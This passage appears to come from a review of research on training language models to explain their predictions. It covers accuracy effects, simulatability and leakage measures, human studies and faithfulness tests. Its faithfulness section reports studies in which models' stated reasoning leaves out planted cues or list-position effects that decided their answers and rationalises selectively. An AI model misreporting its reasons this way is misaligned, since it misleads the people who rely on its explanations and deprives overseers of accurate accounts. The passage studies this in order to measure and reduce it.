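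Some of the selector's mistakes matter more than others. Carton and colleagues deleted words at random from the human highlights and found that the advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The per-word loss treats the two mistakes alike, so they changed it to

L_highlight = Σ (1 + λ h_t) × (loss for word t)

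where h_t is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. With λ at 4, missing a highlighted word costs five times as much as before. They also had the selector choose whole sentences, and they tagged the selected words for the classifier instead of hiding the rest.

| Dataset | BERT without highlights | Per-word loss | Best altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
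| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The gain on e-SNLI is not statistically significant. The other two gains are, but each comes from the best of 72 variants, so both are probably somewhat inflated. A further change was to ignore human highlights that led the classifier to a wrong label, which either had no effect on accuracy or reduced it.

Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the tags also weaken the explanation, because the classifier can now use words outside the highlight. Their most accurate models therefore lack the main guarantee of selecting first and then predicting.

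### Explanations in training and at test time

Studies of free-text explanations report everything from large losses in accuracy to near-perfect accuracy, partly because they use explanations differently. The model may see explanations only in training, receive generated explanations at test time, or receive human explanations for the test questions. Sun and colleagues tried all three with a small T5 on the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA. In the table, explanations are part of the model's input, and the sentences in the human ECQA explanations are shuffled.

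| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | Accuracy with CoS-E | Accuracy with ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Human | None | 48.2% | 38.1% |
| Generated | Generated | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| Human | Human | 78.5% | 96.6% |

The model that read human explanations only in training was less accurate than one that never saw any. It had learned to rely on them, and losing them hurt its accuracy more when they were better. This is a reason not to use explanations as input in training if they won't be available later, but it doesn't show that learning to write them is harmful.

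Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, trained T5 to output an explanation along with its answer. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on the first version of CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA. The researchers had expected a loss because the model has more to produce and doesn't explicitly use its explanation to choose the answer. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, however, a small T5 learned labels and explanations as separate tasks, and the explanations made its labels more accurate.

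Generated explanations probably failed in Sun and colleagues' test because another small T5 wrote them. That model could add little information that the answering model lacked, and it passed on its mistakes. Explanations from a stronger model can help. For example, Dhaini and colleagues found that those written by large language models significantly improved other models' performance on natural language inference. Some of that gain may simply come from the large models interpreting the sentences better.

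The high scores with human explanations need the most caution, because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers. Sun and colleagues broke down the 78.5% accuracy for CoS-E by type of explanation. Accuracy was 96.3% when the explanation gave away the answer without adding background knowledge, and 58.0% when it neither gave away the answer nor added knowledge. When it added knowledge without giving away the answer, accuracy was 71.2%, but this group has only 59 questions.

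The paper's best-known figure, a 47% gain from explaining just 5% of the training data, comes from the same 59 questions. It is a relative gain, from 40.7% accuracy to 59.9%. The 40.7% comes from a model that was trained without explanations but given them in the test. Over all the questions, adding explanations to the test input cut that model's accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%, so much of the 47% may be recovery from a drop caused by unfamiliar input.

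Sun and colleagues have better evidence from QuaRTz, a set of questions paired with general facts that don't reveal the answer. One question asks whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the fact is that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. Supplying such facts during both training and testing raised accuracy from 70.9% to 81.5%. Explanations can evidently help a model by giving it information, but someone has to provide them for every new question.

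Yao and colleagues propose to measure the quality of human explanations by how much they help a model. Their score is

(A_both − A_none) + (A_test − A_none)

where A_none is accuracy without explanations, A_both is accuracy with explanations in training and at test time, and A_test is accuracy with explanations only at test time. For ECQA this is (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572), or 0.591, the highest of five datasets. For e-SNLI it is −0.157, because a T5 that had not trained with the explanations was badly confused by them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the frequent negations are to blame. The score doesn't separate information from giveaways, however, and an explanation that consisted only of the correct answer would probably do very well. Hase and Bansal warn that in such tests, the benefit of human labeling can pass for an improvement in the model.

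### What an explanation has to add

Hase and Bansal kept explanations from giving away the answer by letting a model look up explanations of similar training examples, but never the explanation of the input itself. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the model reads 20 numbers and decides, for example, whether 80 occurs more often than 40. The first two numbers determine which pair to compare, according to a code the model isn't given. Each explanation states part of this code.

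With 5,000 training examples and their explanations, the model reached 98% accuracy, about 37 points more than without the explanations. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%. But on e-SNLI and two datasets about relations between words in a sentence, the same method produced no statistically significant gain. On the full e-SNLI dataset, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.4%.

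Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations help only if they let the model infer something it can't infer as well from the input alone. The code in the artificial task meets this condition. "Not all babies are blonde", an explanation from e-SNLI, probably doesn't, since a language model is likely to have learned it already. The explanation must also be relevant to other inputs, and the model must be able to find it and learn how to interpret it.

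The last condition is a reason to doubt that explanations rule out accidental cues. In one experiment, the correct pair of numbers and an irrelevant pair always indicated the same label in training. Explanations that named only the correct pair did not lead the model to prefer it. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, which is what a model would get by predicting "yes" whenever either pair indicated it. The model treated the explanation as two more numbers in the input, whereas a person would read it as an instruction to use that pair.

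### Results with large language models

If explanations help by adding missing steps, they should help most on problems that take several steps. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, where they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to explain and then answer. They used explanations written by GPT-3.5, keeping only those that led to correct answers. Compared with training on answers alone, this method raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four math datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets overall.

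The losses disappeared when Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless markers of the same length, so the extra text alone did not cause them. They also examined 100 questions that only the explaining model got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and only repeated the question in 23. In one case, its explanation led it to misclassify a news story that it could have classified correctly by answering directly. The story was about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, and the model wrote about the company's decisions and chose "Business" instead of "Science/Technology".

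The way explanations enter the loss also matters. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared several arrangements on Chinese datasets, using explanations written by a commercial model. One arrangement trains labels and explanations as separate outputs and minimises

L = (average loss per label word) + (average loss per explanation word)

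With the invented probabilities for the stick pair, the label would make up about a quarter of this loss, compared with 3% of the basic loss. The table shows average accuracy on five kinds of task for Qwen1.5 models of three sizes.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
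| Label, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only training with separate losses beat training on labels at every model size, and the gain was less than half a point for the two larger models. Explaining first lowered accuracy by 12 points in the smallest model and about four in the largest, so the drop may well be even smaller, or absent, in today's much larger models. Shi and colleagues examined cases where explaining first turned a right answer into a wrong one, and found that most of the errors came from misreading the text rather than from faulty logic.

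Other recent results are more favorable. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge the quality of conversations, and adding explanations to the labels improved accuracy on all six datasets. The paper recommends adding explanations even when the model will never have to produce them in use. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training Tulu-2 models on constructed explanations caused no significant drop in classification accuracy.

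Explanations may do more for tasks the model hasn't trained on. Shi and colleagues left out one kind of task at a time and trained on the others. On stance detection (deciding whether a text supports or opposes something), adding explanations raised the smallest model's accuracy from 44.5% to 51.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 87.0% to 89.4%. These figures come from single training runs, but accuracy rose on all four tasks tested. Results with human highlights are less consistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews one earlier study in which highlights improved natural language inference on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and another in which they did not reliably help with unfamiliar text.

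## Whether people understand and can use the explanations

Explanation training is mainly meant to give people reasons they can use, and any gain in accuracy is a secondary benefit. Researchers have tested in several ways whether people can use these reasons, but the easiest tests to run show the least about whether an explanation helps anyone.

### Word overlap

The easiest test is to compare the words of a generated explanation with those of a human one. On e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' predict-first model equalled the annotators' BLEU score of about 22.5, although most of its explanations were wrong. Their two explain-first models scored 24.14 and 27.58. Both matched the wording of the human references more closely than another person's explanation did, but still made many mistakes.

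BLEU ranked the three models in the right order, so it may detect large improvements on a single dataset. But one wrong word can ruin an explanation while hardly changing its score.

BLEU scores can also be misleading when the model predicts the wrong label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts B when the correct label is A. An explanation that supports A will have a higher BLEU score than one that supports B, because the human explanation supports A too, but it would mislead a reader about what the model predicted. BERTScore and other measures of similar meaning have the same problem, since they also compare the model's explanation with the human one.

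### Human ratings

People can recognise a good explanation even if nobody has worded it that way before. In a typical recent study, Sun had 12 people rank 120 explanations of the verdicts on 40 factual claims. They ranked them by helpfulness, coverage of the important information, lack of repetition, consistency and overall quality. Such rankings show which explanations readers find useful for checking a claim, but none of the criteria concerns how the model reached its verdict.

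Ratings also depend on things other than content. *Explainable AI* (2017), a review of psychological research on explanation, reports that people do not judge explanations mainly by whether the stated cause is probably true. They also care about relevance and usefulness, and they tend to prefer simple explanations to more probable ones. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that text that is easy to process seems more truthful and useful, and recommends that human evaluations rate fluency and correctness separately. This matters for supervised explainers in particular, because they learn to write the way people do and will get higher ratings for sounding natural even when they are wrong.

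In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), people chose among recommended items whose explanations were sometimes deliberately too positive or too negative. Some explanations listed attributes with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and others mentioned the same attributes in fluent sentences. The bias usually pushed choices in the same direction in both formats, but the difference between the effects of positive and negative bias tended to be much larger with the lists. This is probably partly because the icons make it obvious whether each attribute counts for or against an item, which may be harder to see in fluent text.

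### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests measure what an observer can do with an explanation instead of what the observer thinks of it. A basic test has three steps:

1. The observer sees an input and predicts the model's output.
2. The observer sees the same input with the model's explanation and predicts again.
3. The researcher compares both predictions with the model's actual output. The benefit of the explanations is the accuracy in step 2 minus the accuracy in step 1.

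The standard is what the model did, not the correct answer, so an explanation of a mistake can score as well as any other.

An explanation can do well on this test just by revealing the decision. An observer who reads "The salary is too low, so the application fails" can predict "reject" without considering the salary or the application. Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and they count an explanation as leaking if an observer who sees only the explanation can predict the output. The table shows an invented test with 100 loan applications.

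| Explanations | Applications | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | 30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 92 | 22 points |

The overall benefit of 22 points hides the fact that the explanations which did not give away the answer made predictions worse. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives both groups equal weight:

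LAS = (benefit for leaking explanations + benefit for other explanations) / 2

Here it is (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points. A model can no longer raise its score just by leaking more often.

A good reason often makes the conclusion obvious, so leakage is not always a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. The adjustment for leakage is also incomplete, because an explanation consisting only of the word "rejected" would still get the full benefit within the leaking group. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, which makes the score unstable.

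Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the observer and tested four designs, each trained on human explanations. For the human explanations, the observer predicted the human label instead of a model's output. The BLEU scores and observer accuracies in the table are for e-SNLI.

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Observer's accuracy with explanation | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
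| People | none | 98.4% | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Label and explanation as separate outputs | 19.5 | 93.7% | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| The same, but the explanation depends on the predicted label | 19.4 | almost 100% | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explain, then predict from input and explanation | 20.0 | 93.9% | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Explain every possible label, then predict | 20.9 | 99.8% | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The first two model designs had nearly the same BLEU score, but one helped the observer and the other misled it. The last design did about as well as people, given margins of error of up to 4.5 points.

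These scores measure what helps a T5 model. To test whether they also apply to people, three of the researchers played the observer for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but how much individual explanations helped them correlated only weakly with how much they helped T5 (0.29). The researchers were better than T5 at predicting human labels but worse at predicting model outputs.

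Crowd workers also gave the explanations 902 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings did not correlate with LAS, but they were higher for explanations that leaked the answer. On e-SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. The difference is small, but it suggests that raters partly reward an explanation for stating the answer.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Leakage matters less if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though that answer is correct.

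In their test, language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators decide which answer, if any, follows from the explanation, and the researchers then put the questions to the model. Two scores summarise the results:

precision = questions where the expected and actual answers match / questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions it settles

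"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it can be used to answer a wider range of questions, though it may be less precise.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explaining before answering made no clear difference. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there.

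Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012, while the correlation between raters was 0.388. Noisy ratings can't explain a gap that large, so this is good evidence that convincing explanations don't necessarily help people predict what a model will do.

The annotators did not always agree on which answers they could predict from an explanation. Some thought an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans was enough to predict the answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, and others did not. A bigger weakness is that precision has no baseline. Readers might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation.

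Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, restore the baseline and divide the benefit by the largest benefit possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. The pairs came from seven datasets, and most were real records that differed in at most two features. The observers were five language models, not people. Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. GPT-5.2's explanations raised it from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Explanations helped most on predicting diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%).

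Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading, although some observers may have been wrong before they saw the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

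To test whether the explanations had to come from the model itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, to between 28% and 33%. They argue that this drop reflects models' knowledge of themselves, but other models' explanations still provided most of the benefit. Observers without explanations also tended to overestimate how often the model would change its answer, and explanations roughly halved this error. A reminder that the answer often stays the same might have achieved some of that reduction.

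### Tests with people

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether explanations help people get the right answer themselves. They used StrategyQA rather than e-SNLI or CommonsenseQA because people already do well on the latter two and have little to learn from a model. Five crowd workers answered each question before and after reading a model's explanation, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They counted an explanation as useful only if the majority answer changed from wrong to right.

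| Model | Example explanations | Model's own accuracy | People wrong, then right | People right both times | People wrong after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million parameters | 1,648, in training | 67.0% | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 128, in training | 56.7% | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 6, in the prompt | 60.0% | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% |

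The small T5 had the most example explanations and the most accurate answers, but its explanations helped people least and probably also did harm. People who read GPT-3's explanations were right both before and after reading them on 53.9% of the questions. If the small T5's readers started out knowing about as much, its explanations must have led them to abandon a right answer on at least 13% of the questions.

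This shows that a supervised explainer can do well on its task and still explain badly. It doesn't show that training on explanations is worse than prompting, because GPT-3 is more than 200 times larger and stores far more facts. Training the small T5 further, with a reward for explanations that helped another model answer related questions, raised its share of useful explanations only to 17.0%.

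Joshi and colleagues also used BERTScore to measure how similar each explanation was to the human one. Similarity had almost no relation to usefulness (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Human explanations were still the most helpful when people answered new, related questions, so the content of a human explanation matters even if similarity to it is a poor measure of usefulness.

Useful explanations were not always true. One helped people work out that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, but it dated that movement, which flourished in the 1920s, to the late 1600s.

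In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation. The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance in a study this small. Confidence rose much more, though seeing the same question a second time may explain some of that.

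The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled people. After reading one that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, concluding that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous.

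Language models benefited far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model observer gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15. Part of these gains may come from the model observers guessing more often, since they could decline to predict. On the questions that people also answered, a model observer's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no questions. Gains measured with model observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore greatly overstate what people would gain.

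### Written reasons and feature scores

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares written explanations with an unsupervised method. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The unsupervised method scores each sentence or word of the passage by its effect on the answer. A template then turns the top-scoring sentence or word into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" followed by the sentence.

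The observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
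| Top-scoring sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence and word, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top-scoring evidence, rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-scoring word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The stiff template with one whole sentence helped the observer at least three times as much as the fluent explanations written after the answer. The evidence helped very little once it was rewritten in better prose, perhaps because the rewriter condensed it to a single short sentence. Single words did not help at all. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency, which seems right, at least for a model observer.

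The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the statement that the passage does not mention this office. This nearly reveals the model's answer to the observer, so leakage may account for some of the gain. Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the observer was predicting the other two models' answers, so much of it is about the passage rather than Llama. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to the user helped observers more than their long reasoning did. The ranking of these methods may therefore depend on the task.

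### How much more understandable supervised explanations are

None of these studies directly tests whether people predict the same model better with explanations from a supervised explainer or from an unsupervised method. The 2026 studies prompted general-purpose models instead of training them on explanations for the task, and most of their observers were models. In the comparison by Strout and colleagues described earlier, people preferred supervised highlights about twice as often as unsupervised ones, but they were judging how well the highlights supported a label.

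There is good evidence that training on human explanations produces text or highlights that resemble people's and that people often like, but little evidence that it helps people understand the model. In a convincing test, researchers would train one model to explain itself, apply sentence scoring to the same model, and have people predict its answers to new questions using each kind of explanation. They should also record participants' confidence, because confidence rose much more than accuracy among Hong and Roth's volunteers.

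## Whether the explanations match how the model decided

An explanation can misdescribe how a model decided even when people like it and predict the model's answers better after reading it. Training on human explanations does little to prevent this, because the loss measures only how closely the model's words match an annotator's, regardless of how the model decided.

### What the loss favors

In the stick example, the model labels the pair "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "empty-handed". Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to the annotator's sentence about sticks and hands, and 0.5 to a truthful sentence about the word "empty-handed". The explanation term of the loss is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Moving all the probability to the annotator's sentence would reduce that term to zero. Training therefore makes the model less likely to state its own reasons whenever they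 differ from the annotator's.

Training could also remove the conflict by changing how the model decides. If learning to write about sticks and hands led the model to use them when choosing the label, the annotator's sentence would become true of the model's decision. This may happen to some extent, because the label and the explanation usually come from shared parameters, but the loss doesn't require it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) points out that a large network may learn both tasks well without using the same information for each.

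### Copying the expert

TED aims to replicate the reasoning of a human expert, and Hind and colleagues accept that it does not examine the model's own reasoning. They think that methods which look inside a model suit the engineers who build it, while taught explanations suit people who make decisions with the system's help, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. They cite European data protection guidance that organisations should explain the rationale behind a decision simply, without necessarily giving a complex explanation of the algorithm.

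This is a good argument for explanations in simple, familiar terms, but a much weaker one for explanations that nobody has checked against the model, since a simple account can be false. An applicant needs to know how the model decided to judge whether the decision was fair and what to change to get a different one. Suppose a lender's model rejects an application because of debt but gives the reason as "insufficient salary". The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is rejected again. A regulator who reads a thousand such reasons learns what the lender's staff consider acceptable grounds for rejection. If the model relied on applicants' postcodes, the reasons would not reveal it, because no expert would have listed postcodes as a reason.

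Hind and colleagues also suggest that training a model on explanations may reduce bias, because experts will find a biased decision harder to justify. That could expose bias in the training data. But a model can pick up a bias that no expert intended, such as the one about postcodes, and still output a reason that sounds acceptable.

Their reply is more convincing where the model has learned to decide as the expert does. In the loan experiment, every reason implied a label, and Hind and colleagues got their 99.6% label accuracy by deriving the labels from the predicted reasons. A classifier that follows the rules so closely on new applications probably changes its decision when an applicant's debt crosses the cutoff. But they had altered the labels to agree with the rules. A model that predicted actual repayment better than the rules did would have had to use other information, which the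 eight listed reasons could not have expressed. They also scored the predicted reasons only against the supplied ones. They could easily have tested the classifier directly by changing the debt figure that the reason refers to, running the classifier again and seeing whether the decision changed.

### Contradictory explanations

Another check is to look for explanations that contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with the most successful of the original e-SNLI models, which writes an explanation and then predicts the label from the explanation alone. They kept the premise of each test pair and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model contradict what it had written before:

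1. They took the model's explanation and made contradictory versions of it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. They gave the premise and a contradictory version to a second network, trained to work backward from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. They ran the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and checked whether it wrote one of the contradictory versions word for word.

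From 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of the distinct ones by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests that about 443 of the 540 are realistic. In one case, the premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

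The search found contradictions for only about 4.5% of the test pairs, and three attempts to find them by hand failed. Contradictions are probably rare in ordinary use, although the search missed any that the model worded differently. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) describes a later version of the attack that finds more of them in less time.

According to Camburu and colleagues, contradictory explanations mean that either at least one explanation is unfaithful or the model decided badly at least once, and they don't try to determine which. But this model's label classifier reads only the explanation, so the false sentence about snowboarding did lead to the label "contradiction". The fault is in how the model came to write that sentence, not in a false report of what produced the label. A model that predicts the label first could write the same two sentences without either of them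 affecting its labels.

### Shared noise and shared words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether labels and explanations generally depend on the same information, whereas a search for contradictions finds individual failures. They trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters to write a label followed by an explanation, using e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. They then disturbed the model in two ways.

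One test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. The labels and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. If noise had ruined one but not the other, the two could not have been closely linked. For a CoS-E question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

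The other test used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked those words throughout the data and retrained the model, and the quality of its explanations fell more than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation also reduced label accuracy more than random masking did.

These results held for all three datasets, so T5's explanations are probably related to its labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In the stick pair, for example, a model that relies only on "empty-handed" would probably pass both tests while still giving the wrong reason for its label. Strong noise would obscure the whole sentence pair, so the label and the explanation would fail together. Masking "empty-handed" would also hurt both, because the annotator's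 sentence uses that word.

Designers can tie the label more closely to the explanation by letting the label classifier read only the explanation, as select-then-predict models do with highlights. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this works poorly for free text. People write explanations for readers who know the question, and a classifier given human explanations from the later version of CoS-E picked the correct answer 68.6% of the time without the question and 80.8% with it.

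### Cues that explanations leave out

Researchers can get stronger evidence by controlling one influence on the answer. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that models often left the cue out of their written reasoning and interpreted the evidence selectively to fit the suggested answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on models that reason at length before answering. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* cites their work among studies suggesting that such models are more faithful, though still far from reliable.

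A model's reasoning can very often omit a cue that changed its answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in SNLI questions and had a second model read the reasoning of the openly available model gpt-oss-120b. The second model recognised only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer.

Models' explanations also leave out influences that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

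These experiments show that a model can give sensible reasons for an answer when something else determined it. Most of them use general-purpose models that weren't trained on example explanations for the task, so they don't show that such training makes the problem worse.

### Targets made by removing words

The obvious remedy is to measure the model's behavior first and make target explanations from the measurements, as Li and colleagues did by deleting words and recording the new output. *Investigating Training and Generalization* does this with single words. If ŷ is the label the model predicted for a text x, the influence of a word w is

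I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blacked out)

The word with the greatest influence becomes the target. For "I hate waking up early", labeled "negative", it might be "hate". The study turns this word into three forms of explanation, in which the model names the word, repeats the text with the word blacked out, or replaces the word so that the label should change, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if editing the text accordingly changes the model's label.

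The study trained two Tulu-2 models on 50,000 such examples for each task and form. The table shows the share of faithful explanations from the larger, 13-billion-parameter model before and after training. The tasks are judging whether a social media post is positive or negative, labeling SNLI pairs and sorting news stories by topic.

| Explanation | Posts | SNLI | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
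| Black out the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine scores rose, most of them by a lot. Training on the correct labels instead gave little or no improvement, so the gains came from learning about the model's own behavior, not just from practice on the task. The gains also transferred to other tasks to some extent. After a model learned to name the decisive word in posts, its explanations were 7.2 points more faithful on SNLI and 4.4 points more faithful on news. Training on one form of explanation often improved the others too, but models trained to black out or replace words did poorly on tasks they hadn't trained on.

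Most of the scores are still low, partly because the test is strict. A text often has several words that support the same label, so a word can matter a great deal without deciding the label alone. Even with the constructed targets for posts, blacking out the chosen word changed the label only about 30% of the time. The test also closely resembles the procedure that produced the targets, and the study did not examine whether the explanations help people.

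### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts apply the same idea to longer written reasoning. They can't measure the correct reasoning directly, so they measure whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a counterfactual question. Counterfactual Simulation Training has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In the cue experiments, the original question contains a cue and its counterfactual does not. In the experiments with general questions, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a different mixture.
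2. **Run the model on both.** The model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question. For general questions, it writes 16 versions for the original.
3. **Test the reasoning.** An observer, which is another language model, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The observer also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
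4. **Collect good and bad examples.** If no version passes, the model rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly. In the cue experiments, the rewriting states openly that the cue influenced the answer. Reasoning that fails the test becomes a bad example.
5. **Train the model.** Training makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. The process then returns to the second step, for up to six rounds.

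Writing r⁺ and y⁺ for the reasoning and answer of a good example, and r⁻ and y⁻ for those of a bad one, the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning made the observer's prediction better or worse than its prediction from the answer alone. Much of the training text still consists of explanations that the model learns to reproduce, but unlike in e-SNLI, each good example has passed a test against what the model did.

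Mentioning the cue every time would not be faithful either, because many cues have no effect. Hase and Potts therefore score the observer's predictions by

G-mean = √(share of influential cues recognised × share of other cases correctly cleared)

An observer that never suspects a cue scores zero on this measure, even if cues change so few answers that it is usually right.

### What the training improved

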